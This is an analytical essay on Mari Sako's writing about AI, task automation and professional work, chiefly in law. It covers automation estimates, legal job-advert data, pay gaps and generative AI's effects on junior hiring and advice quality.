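# Mari Sako on AI, automation and the future of professional jobs

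## Sako's 2020 argument that AI automates tasks, not jobs

In April 2020, Mari Sako argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Professional Work* that AI automates tasks rather than jobs, and that the professions help to decide what becomes of the tasks afterwards. The article is one of her "Technology Strategy and Management" columns for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Sako is Professor of Management Studies at the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School, where she studies global business strategy and, more recently, how professionals such as lawyers respond to digital technology. According to the university's *Professor Mari Sako* page, her work on professionals draws on fieldwork from the 1990s and 2000s at carmakers and their suppliers in Japan, Europe and the United States.

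A task here is a piece of work, such as reviewing a contract. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does, and an occupation is a statistician's category of similar jobs. Sako defines professionals as she did in her 2013 column "The Business of Professionals", as people with an expertise, a body of knowledge and a service ethic. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott used the word "jurisdiction" for the link between a profession and the work it claims, as medicine claims the diagnosis of illness. Sako does not use that word in 2020, but her "exclusive domain of expertise" means nearly the same thing. She has been interested in Abbott since at least 2006, when the blog post *Four Pillars* credited an "Abbott to Sako to me snowball" for its author's thinking about the professions.

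### From craft work to machine learning

Sako begins with the second industrial revolution, the age of electricity and mass production, when engineers broke craftsmen's work into standard tasks that semi-skilled workers could do on an assembly line. From the 1950s, computers took over repetitive mental work such as financial calculation. She thinks professional work has been broken into tasks in the same way ever since, first with computers and now with AI.

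Breaking a job into tasks changes what a machine can do. Frey and Osborne (2013) give the example of construction in *The Future of Employment*. Work on a building site varies with the layout and the weather, which makes it hard for a robot, but prefabrication moves much of it into a factory, where conditions hardly vary. Reorganising work can therefore make a task automatable without any advance in robots.

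Sako writes that two propositions had become compelling before machine learning spread. The first was that computers automate tasks, not whole jobs, beginning with "routine" tasks that people can write down as rules. Financial analysts, for example, could automate predicting share prices but not interpreting the predictions or advising clients. The second was that computers substitute for people in some tasks and complement them in others, and so raise demand for human work. Automated calculation replaced human calculation, but demand for more calculation created work for programmers.

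Machine learning undermines the routine test because the computer infers its rules from data, so nobody has to state them first. Sako borrows the term "AI fallacy" from the legal technologist Richard Susskind and the economist Daniel Susskind, who use it for the assumption that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, a paper drawn from their 2015 book, admit to having made this mistake themselves. In the 1980s they built a legal advice system by interviewing the leading expert on one British statute and turning his explanations into rules. Chess mastery seemed safe from automation by that method, since the champion Garry Kasparov could not have explained how he played. In 1997 he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, which could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player explores perhaps 100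 in a turn.

Being unable to explain how they do a task therefore gives professionals no reason, by itself, to think a machine cannot do it. Sako suggests that machines may be codifying more of what used to be tacit, or that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks may no longer apply, because a machine's rules need not resemble a person's at all. She seems to lean towards the second explanation. Under the first, one could still rank tasks by how tacit they are and expect the most tacit to be automated last, but under the second that ranking would not predict the order, and the column offers no other test.

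AI also creates tasks. Sako takes three from a 2017 article by James Wilson, Paul Daugherty and Nicola Bianzino, remarking that what they call new jobs are really tasks:

- Trainers teach a system how to perform, for instance how a digital assistant should detect sarcasm or show empathy.
- Explainers know the inner workings of an algorithm and can tell a non-technical colleague, say in human resources, why it picked a certain candidate.
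- Sustainers check that a system runs as its designers intended and deal with unintended consequences.

These tasks seem to call for different kinds of knowledge, so Sako doubts that anyone can say in advance who will do them. A compliance officer or a new group of experts might take on the sustaining work, for example.

### Why the estimates ran from 9% to 96%

The column opens with three published estimates of the share of jobs that automation threatens: 9%, 47% and 96%. Sako attributes much of the spread to differences in how researchers combine tasks into jobs. She is right, though the three studies also counted different things.

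The 47% comes from Frey and Osborne. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they judged that machines could do all of its tasks. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier on nine features of those occupations, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations at 0.7 or above held 47% of US employment. The figure is therefore a share of workers, although Sako's column describes it as a share of the 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne estimated what might be technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two" and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost.

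Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the same scores but dropped the assumption that everybody in an occupation does the same work. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, they estimated how those tasks and other characteristics related to the scores in the United States, then predicted a score for each worker in 21 countries. On average, 9% of workers scored 70% or higher, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. The US figure was also 9%, compared with 47% by the older method. Bookkeeping clerks illustrate why the figures differ. Frey and Osborne gave that occupation a 98% chance of automation, yet only 24% of the people in it do jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Some of the fall may also be statistical, since predicted scores tend to cluster towards the middle, leaving fewer people above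 a fixed 70% cut-off.

The 96% comes from *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), which used a method devised by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Webb extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of 16,400 AI patents and looked for similar pairs in official descriptions of each occupation's tasks. At least one task matched in 740 of 769 occupations. A match could mean that AI would do the task or help a person do it, and Muro and colleagues warned against reading it as a forecast of lost work. They put only about 18% of US employment in their high-exposure group.

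An invented example shows how much the method of adding up tasks can by itself change an estimate of job automation. Three occupations have five tasks each, and machines can do one task in occupation A, three in B and all five in C.

| Invented occupation | Automatable tasks | "At risk" if over 70% of tasks | "At risk" if over half | "At risk" if any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 (20%) | No | No | Yes |
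| B | 3 of 5 (60%) | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 5 of 5 (100%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 9 of 15 (60%) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The technology is the same in every column, but the headline figure ranges from a third of occupations to all of them. The real studies are more complicated, since Frey and Osborne and Arntz and colleagues applied their 70% cut-off to a predicted score, not a count of tasks. The any-task rule is the least informative because almost every occupation passes it. RAND (2023) found that by 1989 every US occupation already had some exposure to technology patents in general. Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) have since used a half-of-tasks rule in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*. They estimated that more than 30% of workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted by generative AI.

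The choice of study also affects who looks vulnerable. Sako writes that better education no longer protects people against technological unemployment, and she focuses on professionals because they are said to be the most threatened. Of her three sources, only Muro and colleagues support this, finding exposure highest among people with bachelor's degrees. In the other two, risk falls as education rises. Theirs was also the only study to examine AI separately from robots and ordinary software, so Sako's focus on professionals was probably the better choice, but the evidence for it in 2020 was based on patent titles.

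### A lawyer's advice as three tasks

Sako's main example is a lawyer advising a client. She divides the work into defining the client's problem, reviewing the relevant documents, and explaining the result to the client, a sequence close to what Abbott called diagnosis, inference and treatment. Machines replace the lawyer in reviewing the documents. Sako seems to leave the other two tasks to the lawyer, since she names no machine for either. Using machines also creates a need for data scientists, and for project managers to run a team drawn from several professions.

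By 2020, document review was a reasonable example of a task for machines. Susskind and Susskind cite a program at the bank J.P. Morgan that scanned commercial loan agreements in seconds, work that reportedly took lawyers about 360,000 hours. Explaining was a less secure example of a task for humans. It resembles a financial analyst's advice to clients, which Sako had listed among the things computers could not do before machine learning. She had just argued that the old reasons for such lists no longer held. In *How Generative AI Fits into Knowledge Work* (2024), she wrote that generative AI comes closer to giving advice than earlier kinds of AI did.

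The example also shows that whether AI automates a task or a job depends partly on how people have organised the work. Frey and Osborne put paralegals in their high-risk group and lawyers in their low-risk group, and expected automated legal research to complement lawyers. A machine that reviews documents threatens an occupation if paralegals do most of the reviewing, but removes only a task if junior lawyers do it alongside other work.

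### Who regroups the tasks

Once a job has been split into tasks, someone has to recombine them, and Sako uses this "rebundling" to explain the role of the professions. She argues that norms, as well as technology, determine which tasks machines do and which people do. Social and ethical norms may keep a human involved, and professional norms, sometimes backed by regulation, let one group claim a field for itself. For example, only licensed doctors may practise medicine. They may delegate some of their work to machines, but she expects them to keep overseeing it.

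She gives no data for this and argues from the rules as they stood. Arntz and colleagues lend her argument some support, since they count legal and ethical obstacles among the reasons firms often don't automate work even when it is technically possible. But a profession can keep its oversight and still lose jobs, because a licence determines who may sign off a piece of work, not how many people the work needs. If one lawyer can check what ten used to draft, the profession keeps its jurisdiction, but most of its members may need to find other work.

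Sako argues that rebundling depends on professional control, meaning a profession's power over who does which tasks. Her later work distinguishes "protective" control, where a profession keeps new tasks for its own members or their subordinates, from "connective" control, where it shares them with other professions. Because hospitals and companies increasingly rely on mixed teams, she expects more "hybrid professionals", who stay expert in one field and learn to work with the expertise of others. Doctors might extend their domain from treating patients to controlling the quality of care as a whole, or a new kind of practitioner might run AI-assisted care. Computing professionals could take on all the training, explaining and sustaining tasks, and their code of ethics already obliges them to monitor how far their systems have become part of society's infrastructure. Sako finds a separate AI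 profession equally plausible, and thinks that the more widespread AI becomes, the harder it will be for the existing computing profession to absorb the extra tasks.

### The Susskinds' less protected future

Richard and Daniel Susskind share most of Sako's premises but reach a much less comfortable conclusion for professionals. They also want people to think in terms of tasks, and they see professional work breaking into parts. They describe two futures, one in which technology makes traditional professionals more efficient and one in which machines, or people very unlike today's doctors and lawyers, take over the tasks. They expect the two to coexist for some time and the second to prevail in the long run.

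They object to what they call the "grand bargain", under which society gives each profession exclusive rights over certain services and trusts it to look after the expertise. They think this made sense when expertise was held in print and in people's heads. Now, they argue, most people cannot afford first-rate professionals, and online systems could share the same knowledge far more widely, so the bargain is no longer fit for purpose. Sako treats the bargain as a force that will shape the outcome, whereas they think technology is making it obsolete and society would do well to reconsider it.

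*Accommodating machine learning algorithms*, a paper on professional service firms, places the Susskinds' "end of the professions" at one extreme of the debate and contrasts it with the new business models and kinds of work that Sako described with the legal scholar John Armour. The two positions are closer than this contrast suggests. The Susskinds expect redeployment rather than mass unemployment in the medium run, list 13 new roles for professionals, and deny being technological determinists.

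Sako and the Susskinds disagree mainly about how long licensing can keep work within a profession. The professional oversight Sako describes operates only when a professional still handles the work, and the Susskinds cite cases where none does. They report that almost 48 million Americans prepare their tax returns with online software instead of going to an adviser. This is a good example of a profession losing work without losing any legal privilege, but it is a weaker guide to surgery or advocacy in court, because people were always free to do their own tax returns.

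Sako acknowledges that she leaves much undecided. She does not forecast how many professional jobs will survive, and she expects the bundling of tasks to differ between occupations. She writes that the professional control perspective gives only "some hint" of how new occupations might arise. The idea is also rather hard to refute. If lawyers take on the task of explaining an algorithm, that is professional control, but if a new AI profession takes the task from them, one could say the newcomers are exercising professional control too. A test would need to examine whom employers hire for the new tasks, and whether that changes where a profession has stronger control.

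## Who gets the new digital tasks: the 2022 study of legal job adverts

In *Future of professional work* (Journal of Professions and Organization, 2022), Sako, Qian and Attolini compared job adverts in Britain and the United States to see whom employers try to hire when legal work calls for digital skills. They expected the answer to depend on how the legal profession controls its work. Some of their predictions held and others failed. Their most striking result is that American employers offered lawyers lower pay for jobs that required digital skills. This may have a simpler explanation than the one they give.

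### Four ways to settle who does a task

Abbott used "settlement" to mean an arrangement that decides which occupation does a contested piece of work. Sako and colleagues focus on four of his types of settlement. They define a profession's jurisdictional control as its power to keep or change its settlements when something such as a new technology disturbs them.

Their distinction between protective and connective control adapts one that Mirko Noordegraaf drew between two kinds of professionalism. Each kind of control should favour different settlements:

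| Settlement | Who does a new digital task in a law firm | Control that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | Lawyers themselves | Protective |
| Subordinate jurisdiction | Paralegals or assistants whom lawyers supervise | Protective |
| Division of labour | Data scientists, who have their own share of the work | Connective |
| Advisory jurisdiction | Lawyers, with data scientists advising them | Connective |

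One piece of work can involve several settlements, as when a mass of electronic documents has to be searched for those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers used to classify the documents with the help of a computer. More recently, non-legal employees have labelled a sample under lawyers' supervision (subordinate jurisdiction). A model trained on these labels then predicts which other documents are relevant. The data scientists who set up the model either advise the lawyers or divide the work with them.

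In *Augmented Lawyering* (2022), Armour, Parnham and Sako drew on more than fifty interviews and a survey to distinguish lawyers who are "producers" of legal technology from those who are "consumers". A producer helps to build or run a system, usually in a team with data scientists and project managers, and may have a title such as "legal engineer". A consumer uses the system's output to advise clients. Producers are much easier to identify from job adverts, because an advert for a consumer may not mention digital skills even if AI has changed most of the job.

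### How the study measured control

Nobody records how protective a profession is, so Sako and colleagues used three comparisons as stand-ins:

- **Traditional firms against alternative business structures in the UK.** Since the Legal Services Act 2007, solicitors in England and Wales have been able to own and manage a law firm together with non-lawyers, under a licence for an "alternative business structure". Traditional firms, which only lawyers own, count as protective.
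- **The US against the UK.** The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which most states have adopted, forbids lawyers to share fees or form partnerships with non-lawyers. American regulators also police the "unauthorized practice of law" in every area of law, while British solicitors have exclusive rights only over certain activities, such as speaking in court. The US therefore counts as protective.
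- **The legal sector against other sectors.** Lawyers dominate law firms, but in other companies they may be outnumbered by professionals of equal standing. The legal sector counts as protective.

The adverts came from Burning Glass Technologies, which collected vacancies daily from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. For 2014 to 2020, it had 891,803 adverts from the UK legal sector and 789,270 from the American one. Sako and colleagues added adverts for legal staff in other sectors and sorted the jobs into lawyers, other legal staff (mainly paralegals, legal assistants and secretaries) and non-legal staff, such as data scientists and project managers.

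An advert counted as digital if it required at least one skill from a list of more than a hundred terms, ranging from "machine learning" and "Python" to "workflow" and "document review". Sako and colleagues calculated the share of each firm's adverts that were digital in each year. They used regressions to estimate how much that share differed between the protective and connective sides of each comparison, allowing for the year, the number of adverts and the firm's ratio of lawyers to other staff.

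### Whom employers asked for digital skills

If the theory is right, lawyers and other legal staff should have higher digital shares under protective control, and non-legal staff should have lower ones. The table gives the estimated differences in percentage points, with the protective side of each comparison named first.

| Comparison | Lawyers | Other legal staff | Non-legal staff |
|---|---|---|---|
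| *Prediction* | *Higher* | *Higher* | *Lower* |
| Traditional v alternative UK firms | −0.1 (not significant) | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| US v UK | +1.2 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| Legal v non-legal sectors | −2.1 | +0.8 | Not tested |

The comparison between countries gives the theory its best support. The gap of 1.2 points is proportionally large, because only 1–2% of British lawyers' adverts asked for digital skills, compared with 2–3% of American ones. American employers also seem to have relied more on paralegals and assistants for this work, as one would expect under subordinate jurisdiction.

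Within the UK, traditional firms were no more likely than alternative ones to want digital skills from lawyers, but they were more likely to want them from other legal staff. The article's description of a chart contradicts this second regression result. Sako and colleagues put the digital share for other legal staff at 1% in traditional firms and 4% in alternative ones, yet they cite the chart as support for their prediction. They may have swapped the two numbers, or the chart may differ from the regression because it doesn't adjust for a firm's size or mix of staff.

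This result also depends on which firms one compares. In a 2021 slide deck, also titled *Future of Professional Work*, Sako, Qian and Attolini compared regulated legal firms with unregulated ones and reported no support for the same prediction. The published article instead compared traditional firms with alternative ones.

Employers outside the legal sector were more likely than those within it to want digital skills from their lawyers, and this gap was larger than the one between the US and the UK.

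Sako and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for non-legal staff failed in both comparisons, and point instead to trends. In the UK, the digital share for non-legal staff rose away from the share for legal staff, which might mean a move towards division of labour. In the US, it fell towards the legal share, which might mean a move towards full or subordinate jurisdiction. This is weak evidence because they did not test the trends statistically and turned to them only after the prediction had failed.

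That prediction may have a deeper problem, because an advert for a data scientist does not show whether the person will work as the lawyers' equal or as their assistant. Sako and colleagues themselves expect a protective profession to keep treating data scientists as support workers. If they are right, a protective law firm could hire many data scientists without giving up any control, and counting the adverts would not distinguish it from a connective firm.

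### The pay gap for American lawyers

Sako and colleagues also predicted that digital skills would earn a smaller premium under protective control. Abbott had written about "professional purity", a profession's ability to keep out matters it considers irrelevant. A profession that insists on purity might see a lawyer who codes as distracted from the law, while a more connective one might pay extra for both skills.

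The median salaries in legal-sector adverts partly fit this:

| Job | With digital skills | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK solicitors | £50,000 | £45,000 | +11% |
| UK paralegals | £28,000 | £22,500 | +24% |
| US lawyers | $66,560 | $90,224 | −26% |
| US paralegals and legal assistants | $52,000 | $45,000 | +16% |

Adverts for American paralegals also offered higher pay when they asked for digital skills. Like those for lawyers, adverts for some other groups offered less: 9% less for American legal support workers ($26,500 against $29,120) and 18% less for a residual category of British legal professionals. Even outside the legal sector, adverts for American lawyers offered 13% less when they asked for digital skills.

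Sako and colleagues then compared adverts from the same firm and found that the premium for lawyers was $5,206 lower in the US than in the UK, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They found no significant difference between the countries for other legal staff. The raw medians imply a much bigger gap for lawyers, of roughly $30,000 in the legal sector and $18,000 elsewhere. Most of the apparent penalty therefore seems to come from differences between the firms that post digital and non-digital adverts, not from how a given firm values the skills.

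The professional-purity explanation probably came after the data as well. *Technology and Innovation in Legal Services* (Sako and Parnham, 2021), a report for the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, had already described the American pay gap using adverts from the same source. It called the gap a puzzle that needed further investigation and offered tight control by the bar as one possible reason. The 2022 article presents lower pay as a hypothesis and then confirms it, but that confirmation should count for less than if the prediction had been made before seeing the data.

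### Document review as another explanation

Low-paid document review could explain part of the gap. This is an inference from the published figures, and Sako and colleagues do not discuss it. American firms and agencies often hire qualified lawyers by the hour to read documents for large lawsuits. The work is repetitive, temporary and poorly paid by lawyers' standards, and it needs no programming. But "document review" is on the keyword list, so the study would count an advert for it as one for digital skills.

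One of the article's own examples shows how easily this can happen. The London firm Freshfields posted an advert for a paralegal in Manchester with 21 required skills, including proofreading, copying and basic internet skills. Only one of these skills, "document review", is on the keyword list.

Other figures also suggest that many of the adverts were for contract reviewers. The difference between American and British lawyers' digital shares was 4.8 points in temporary jobs but only 1.5 in permanent ones. Sako and colleagues take this to mean that American firms bring in temporary lawyers to do digital work, but a large number of adverts for contract reviewers could also explain it. The American median of $66,560 is exactly $32 an hour for a standard working year of 2,080 hours, so the typical digital advert may well have quoted an hourly wage. When Sako and Parnham looked only at jobs with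 the title "attorney", the average penalty was $2,405, compared with $19,564 for the whole lawyer category.

The salary figures also cover only about a fifth of American lawyers' adverts in the legal sector, presumably those that stated pay, compared with 58% of British solicitors' adverts. Digital adverts make up 8% of the American adverts covered but only 2–3% of American lawyers' adverts overall. Employers offering hourly work may be more likely to publish the rate.

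This doesn't prove the point, because the article does not report how many adverts qualified through each keyword. Sako and colleagues could check by rerunning the regressions without "document review". If the pay gap shrank, the original gap would mostly reflect the low pay of contract reviewers, and would be weak evidence that the American bar undervalues coding. The higher digital share for American lawyers might shrink too, since the same adverts would have inflated it.

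### What else differs between the two sides

The regressions explain only 0.1% to 1.6% of the variation in digital shares. The average differences can still be correct, but knowing whether a firm is on the protective side is almost no help in predicting how many digital skills it will ask for.

A more serious difficulty is that the study compares only two countries. Researchers can use hundreds of thousands of adverts to measure the gap between them precisely and still not know its cause. The US and the UK differ in how much evidence the parties to a lawsuit must exchange, how they train lawyers and how their statisticians classify legal jobs, and any of these differences could affect the adverts.

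The comparison within the UK avoids those problems, but the firms it compares often serve different clients. Sako and Parnham note that most alternative business structures do legal work for individuals, such as wills, house sales and injury claims, although the Big Four accounting firms also have licences. A traditional firm that serves large companies may want more digital skills because its cases involve more documents, rather than because of who owns it.

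Sako and colleagues acknowledge that they observed skills rather than tasks. They assumed that people hired for digital skills would do digital work, and they could not tell which tasks the technology was replacing, augmenting or creating. They also say their findings show short-term arrangements, since seven years is brief in the history of a profession. Still, adverts record what employers actually wanted, which is an advantage over the estimates of automation that Sako discussed in 2020.

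### How firms redraw the boundaries

Interviews can show what happens after hiring. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring studied mid-sized accounting and law firms in England between 2018 and 2020 for *How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence* (2023). They held 34 exploratory interviews, including some with technology suppliers, and then 51 with people in firms that were introducing AI. They found four kinds of response.

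Professionals began by defending some of their tasks and giving up others. Lawyers accepted that software could pick out problematic clauses in contracts, which junior lawyers used to do by hand, and reclassified this work as beneath them. "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer", one law firm's innovation manager said. They also insisted more firmly that judgment and advice belonged to qualified people.

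Law firms also began offering new services. Once software could read all of a client's contracts, a firm could offer to warn the client about risks in advance, which would have cost too much with human readers. One firm analysed a client's employment disputes and then sold the client training for its managers to prevent more of them.

Both moves depended on people who could run the systems, so professionals started working with technologists and brought them into client meetings previously reserved for qualified staff. Finally, senior partners changed who could join the leadership. Some firms made technologists partners. Others, whose legal form ruled out full partnership, gave them titles such as "Principal" and a say in decisions.

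These findings support Sako's general claim that professions influence how tasks are regrouped, and they supply a mechanism that job adverts cannot show. They also suggest that protective and connective control can work together, because the same lawyers shared some work with technologists partly to guard their own advisory work. That could be why traditional firms advertised more digital jobs for non-legal staff when Sako and colleagues had predicted fewer. The "Principal" titles make the comparison harder still, because a firm that only lawyers own may still give technologists real influence.

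Faulconbridge and colleagues chose firms that were already adopting AI, and relied largely on what people in those firms told them. Their evidence is therefore better for showing how such changes happen than for showing how common they are. Firms that resisted AI, or tried it and gave up, might look quite different.

### Two futures for lawyers

Sako and colleagues sketch two possible futures. Under protective control, law remains a single profession. It absorbs lawyers with digital skills, delegates other digital work to paralegals and treats data scientists as support staff. The number of lawyers may still fall, because slow adoption of technology keeps legal services expensive and clients buy less of them.

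Under connective control, lawyers rely on data scientists as equals, and the profession may split. Legal engineering and legal operations (running the business side of legal work) could become separate professions whose members would not need a licence to practise law. Disputes that now appear to be among lawyers would then be between professions.

Armour and colleagues give a reason to take the split seriously. They found that large British law firms had mostly kept the traditional partnership, even though the law had allowed alternatives for about a decade. Partnerships are good at attracting and keeping star advisers, but they struggle to recruit technologists, who cannot become partners. Armour and colleagues therefore expect many such firms to remain users of technology and leave companies' in-house teams and specialist suppliers to produce it. The more firms leave this work to others,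 the more likely it is that the lawyers who build these systems will belong to a separate or hybrid profession.

The first future, in which high prices shrink the profession, depends on clients being able to go elsewhere or do without. A large company can move work to its own legal department, and an individual may give up on a claim or try to handle it alone. But where the law requires a lawyer and the client has no choice, slow adoption could keep lawyers' incomes high for a long time.

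## The 2024 column on generative AI and professional advice

The job adverts in the 2022 study ran only to 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI produces new text and images, so it can draft advice as well as find the documents that support it. In her 2024 column, *How Generative AI Fits into Knowledge Work*, Sako argues that generative AI affects some parts of professional work much more than earlier AI did, and that professionals can influence how.

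### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Sako takes from Abbott the idea that all professionals do three things. They classify a problem (diagnosis), reason about it (inference) and act on it (treatment). The terms sound medical, but she applies them to other fields too:

| Professional | Diagnosis | Inference | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Questions and tests the patient | Derives a prognosis from medical knowledge | Prescribes medicine or operates |
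| Litigator | Finds the relevant facts through discovery | Works out the best way to argue the case | Represents the client in court |
| Investment banker | Collects financial information in due diligence | Applies knowledge of finance | Recommends a financial structure for a merger |
| Data scientist | Cleans and explores the data | Builds models to interpret it | Presents the results to a particular audience |

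The boundaries between the parts of professional work are loose. In Sako's 2020 example, document review came after the lawyer had defined the client's problem, but in the 2024 column a litigator's search for facts is itself the diagnosis. Any claim that AI affects one part more than another therefore depends partly on how one labels the tasks.

Inference draws on both theory and practice. A good doctor has studied medicine and seen many patients, and much of what a doctor learns from patients is tacit, meaning the doctor can't fully explain it. Sako quotes the polymath Michael Polanyi: "we know more than we can tell". She uses tacit knowledge to explain what makes professionals good at their work and, as in 2020, does not treat it as a barrier to automation. The economists Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that AI now has tacit knowledge too. It usually can't explain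 what it has learned, which makes its work harder to check.

### How AI joins the three parts together

Sako writes that before ChatGPT, AI mainly affected diagnosis, for instance by analysing medical scans or searching contracts in due diligence. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, describe the same pattern in accounting and law. Inference and treatment changed only indirectly, as professionals learned to interpret and apply what the software found.

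In 2024, Sako expected generative AI to affect all three parts and to let two or three of them happen together. Her example is tax, where an AI model flags cases in which a client has not complied with the law, and from there it is "a short step" to preventing such cases. She later came to see treatment as the hardest part to automate.

If a company pays a designer as a freelancer, older software might check last year's payments and flag that the tax rules probably make the designer an employee. An accountant would then work out whether the rules apply, and advise the company to correct its return or change the contract. A generative system could read the contract before anyone signs it, detect the same problem and redraft the clause. Compliance checks and advice used to be separate services, but would become one. Sako expects something similar in healthcare, where patients may diagnose and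 treat themselves in a single exchange with a chatbot.

The accountant's reasoning is the part most likely to be lost. Somebody has to decide what a flag on a screen means, but a redrafted clause looks finished, even though the system may have taken a position on a rule that the client could have disputed.

Older software already let some law firms warn clients about risks in their contracts. With generative AI, the same system can now also write the remedy.

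### Whether juniors will still learn

The first of Sako's three open questions is whether AI will speed up juniors' training or let them skip the exploration and mistakes they learn from. She cites a 2023 study in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI recommendations. Those workers were customer service agents, so the study is only indirect evidence about professionals. Autor and Thompson interpret it hopefully, as showing that AI helped new agents master the job sooner.

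An older study of four investment banks, which Faulconbridge and colleagues discuss, suggests that the effect of algorithms on juniors' training depends on how a firm divides the work. In some teams, juniors ran the analytical software and seniors interpreted the results, and the juniors tended to take the output for granted. In others, juniors both ran the software and interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback. These juniors became more expert, had better careers and were more likely to find the software's weaknesses. Both groups used algorithms, so a firm can presumably adopt AI without giving up on training.

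But juniors can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly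 use AI to automate tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused this. Education is the biggest complication. When they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the gap for young workers was 18 percentage points, but it halved to 9 once they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted figures are more accurate if something other than AI hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

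The pandemic also distorted the trend. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so a good part of the fall reversed an earlier gain. The gap between 2022 and 2024 is much smaller in a national survey (2 points) than in the payroll records (13 points). In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, which employ many professionals.

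Other researchers disagree about how much young people have suffered. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two results are partly compatible, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a less exposed job is not unemployed. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France blog post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

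It seems likely that entry-level hiring has weakened in exposed occupations partly because of AI, though how much AI has contributed is very uncertain. The 19% figure is also a poor guide to junior lawyers, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that people can do remotely but that have relatively low exposure to AI.

### Why the same automation can raise or lower a job's value

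Autor and Thompson analyse what happens to the people who stay by dividing the tasks in a job into expert ones, which need specialised knowledge, and inexpert ones, which most workers could do. Automating the inexpert tasks makes the remaining work harder, so fewer people qualify for it and pay tends to rise. Automating the expert tasks allows more people to do the remaining work, so employment tends to grow and pay tends to fall.

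Their main example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers automated over four decades:

| Occupation | What computers took over | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Complex tracking and pricing | −13% | +175% |

They found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by the specialised vocabulary in task descriptions. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. The number of tasks matters separately, because an occupation that loses tasks tends to lose both jobs and pay.

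The same task can be expert work in one job and inexpert work in another. For example, writing basic code is a chore for a senior engineer but the main skill a junior engineer has to offer.

For junior engineers, the framework predicts lower pay and possibly more jobs, but the payroll records so far show nearly the opposite. Young workers lost jobs in exposed occupations while base pay barely changed, and for a time young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers'. Perhaps juniors have lost too many tasks, or pay is slow to adjust. Bonuses and shares, which the records leave out, may also have changed. The framework does not yet explain the entry-level market well.

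In Autor and Thompson's medical example, AI that can diagnose complex conditions could let nurse practitioners take on work now reserved for doctors. Their pay might rise, doctors' pay might fall, and patients in rural areas could get better care. Regulators would have to allow nurses to do this work, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to try to prevent it.

### Quality beyond accuracy

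Sako's second question is how AI affects the quality of professional work. She cites a 2023 Thomson Reuters survey in which professionals tended to regard generative AI as a source of inaccuracy, and wonders why it should not let them do equally good work in less time. Part of the difficulty is that a good summary must be complete and nuanced as well as accurate. A summary of a lease could be accurate in every sentence, for example, and still be of little use to a tenant if it left out the clause on ending the lease early.

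Faulconbridge and colleagues make a related point about how developers test machine learning. Developers usually compare a system's answers with a set of correct ones, which measures factual knowledge but not the know-how an expert uses in handling a case.

According to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models on the whole process of diagnosis and found them much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at reasoning towards one. A test of final answers alone would not have revealed this gap, though newer models may well have narrowed it. Legal and financial advice is even harder to assess because there is often no final answer to check. For example, a client who settles a lawsuit never learns what the court would have decided.

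### Over-reliance, algorithm aversion and imperfect AI

Sako's third question is how much professionals should depend on AI. They can rely on it too much or too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Sako uses the term more loosely, for experienced professionals who ignore a machine because they think it isn't accurate enough, which is sensible if they are right.

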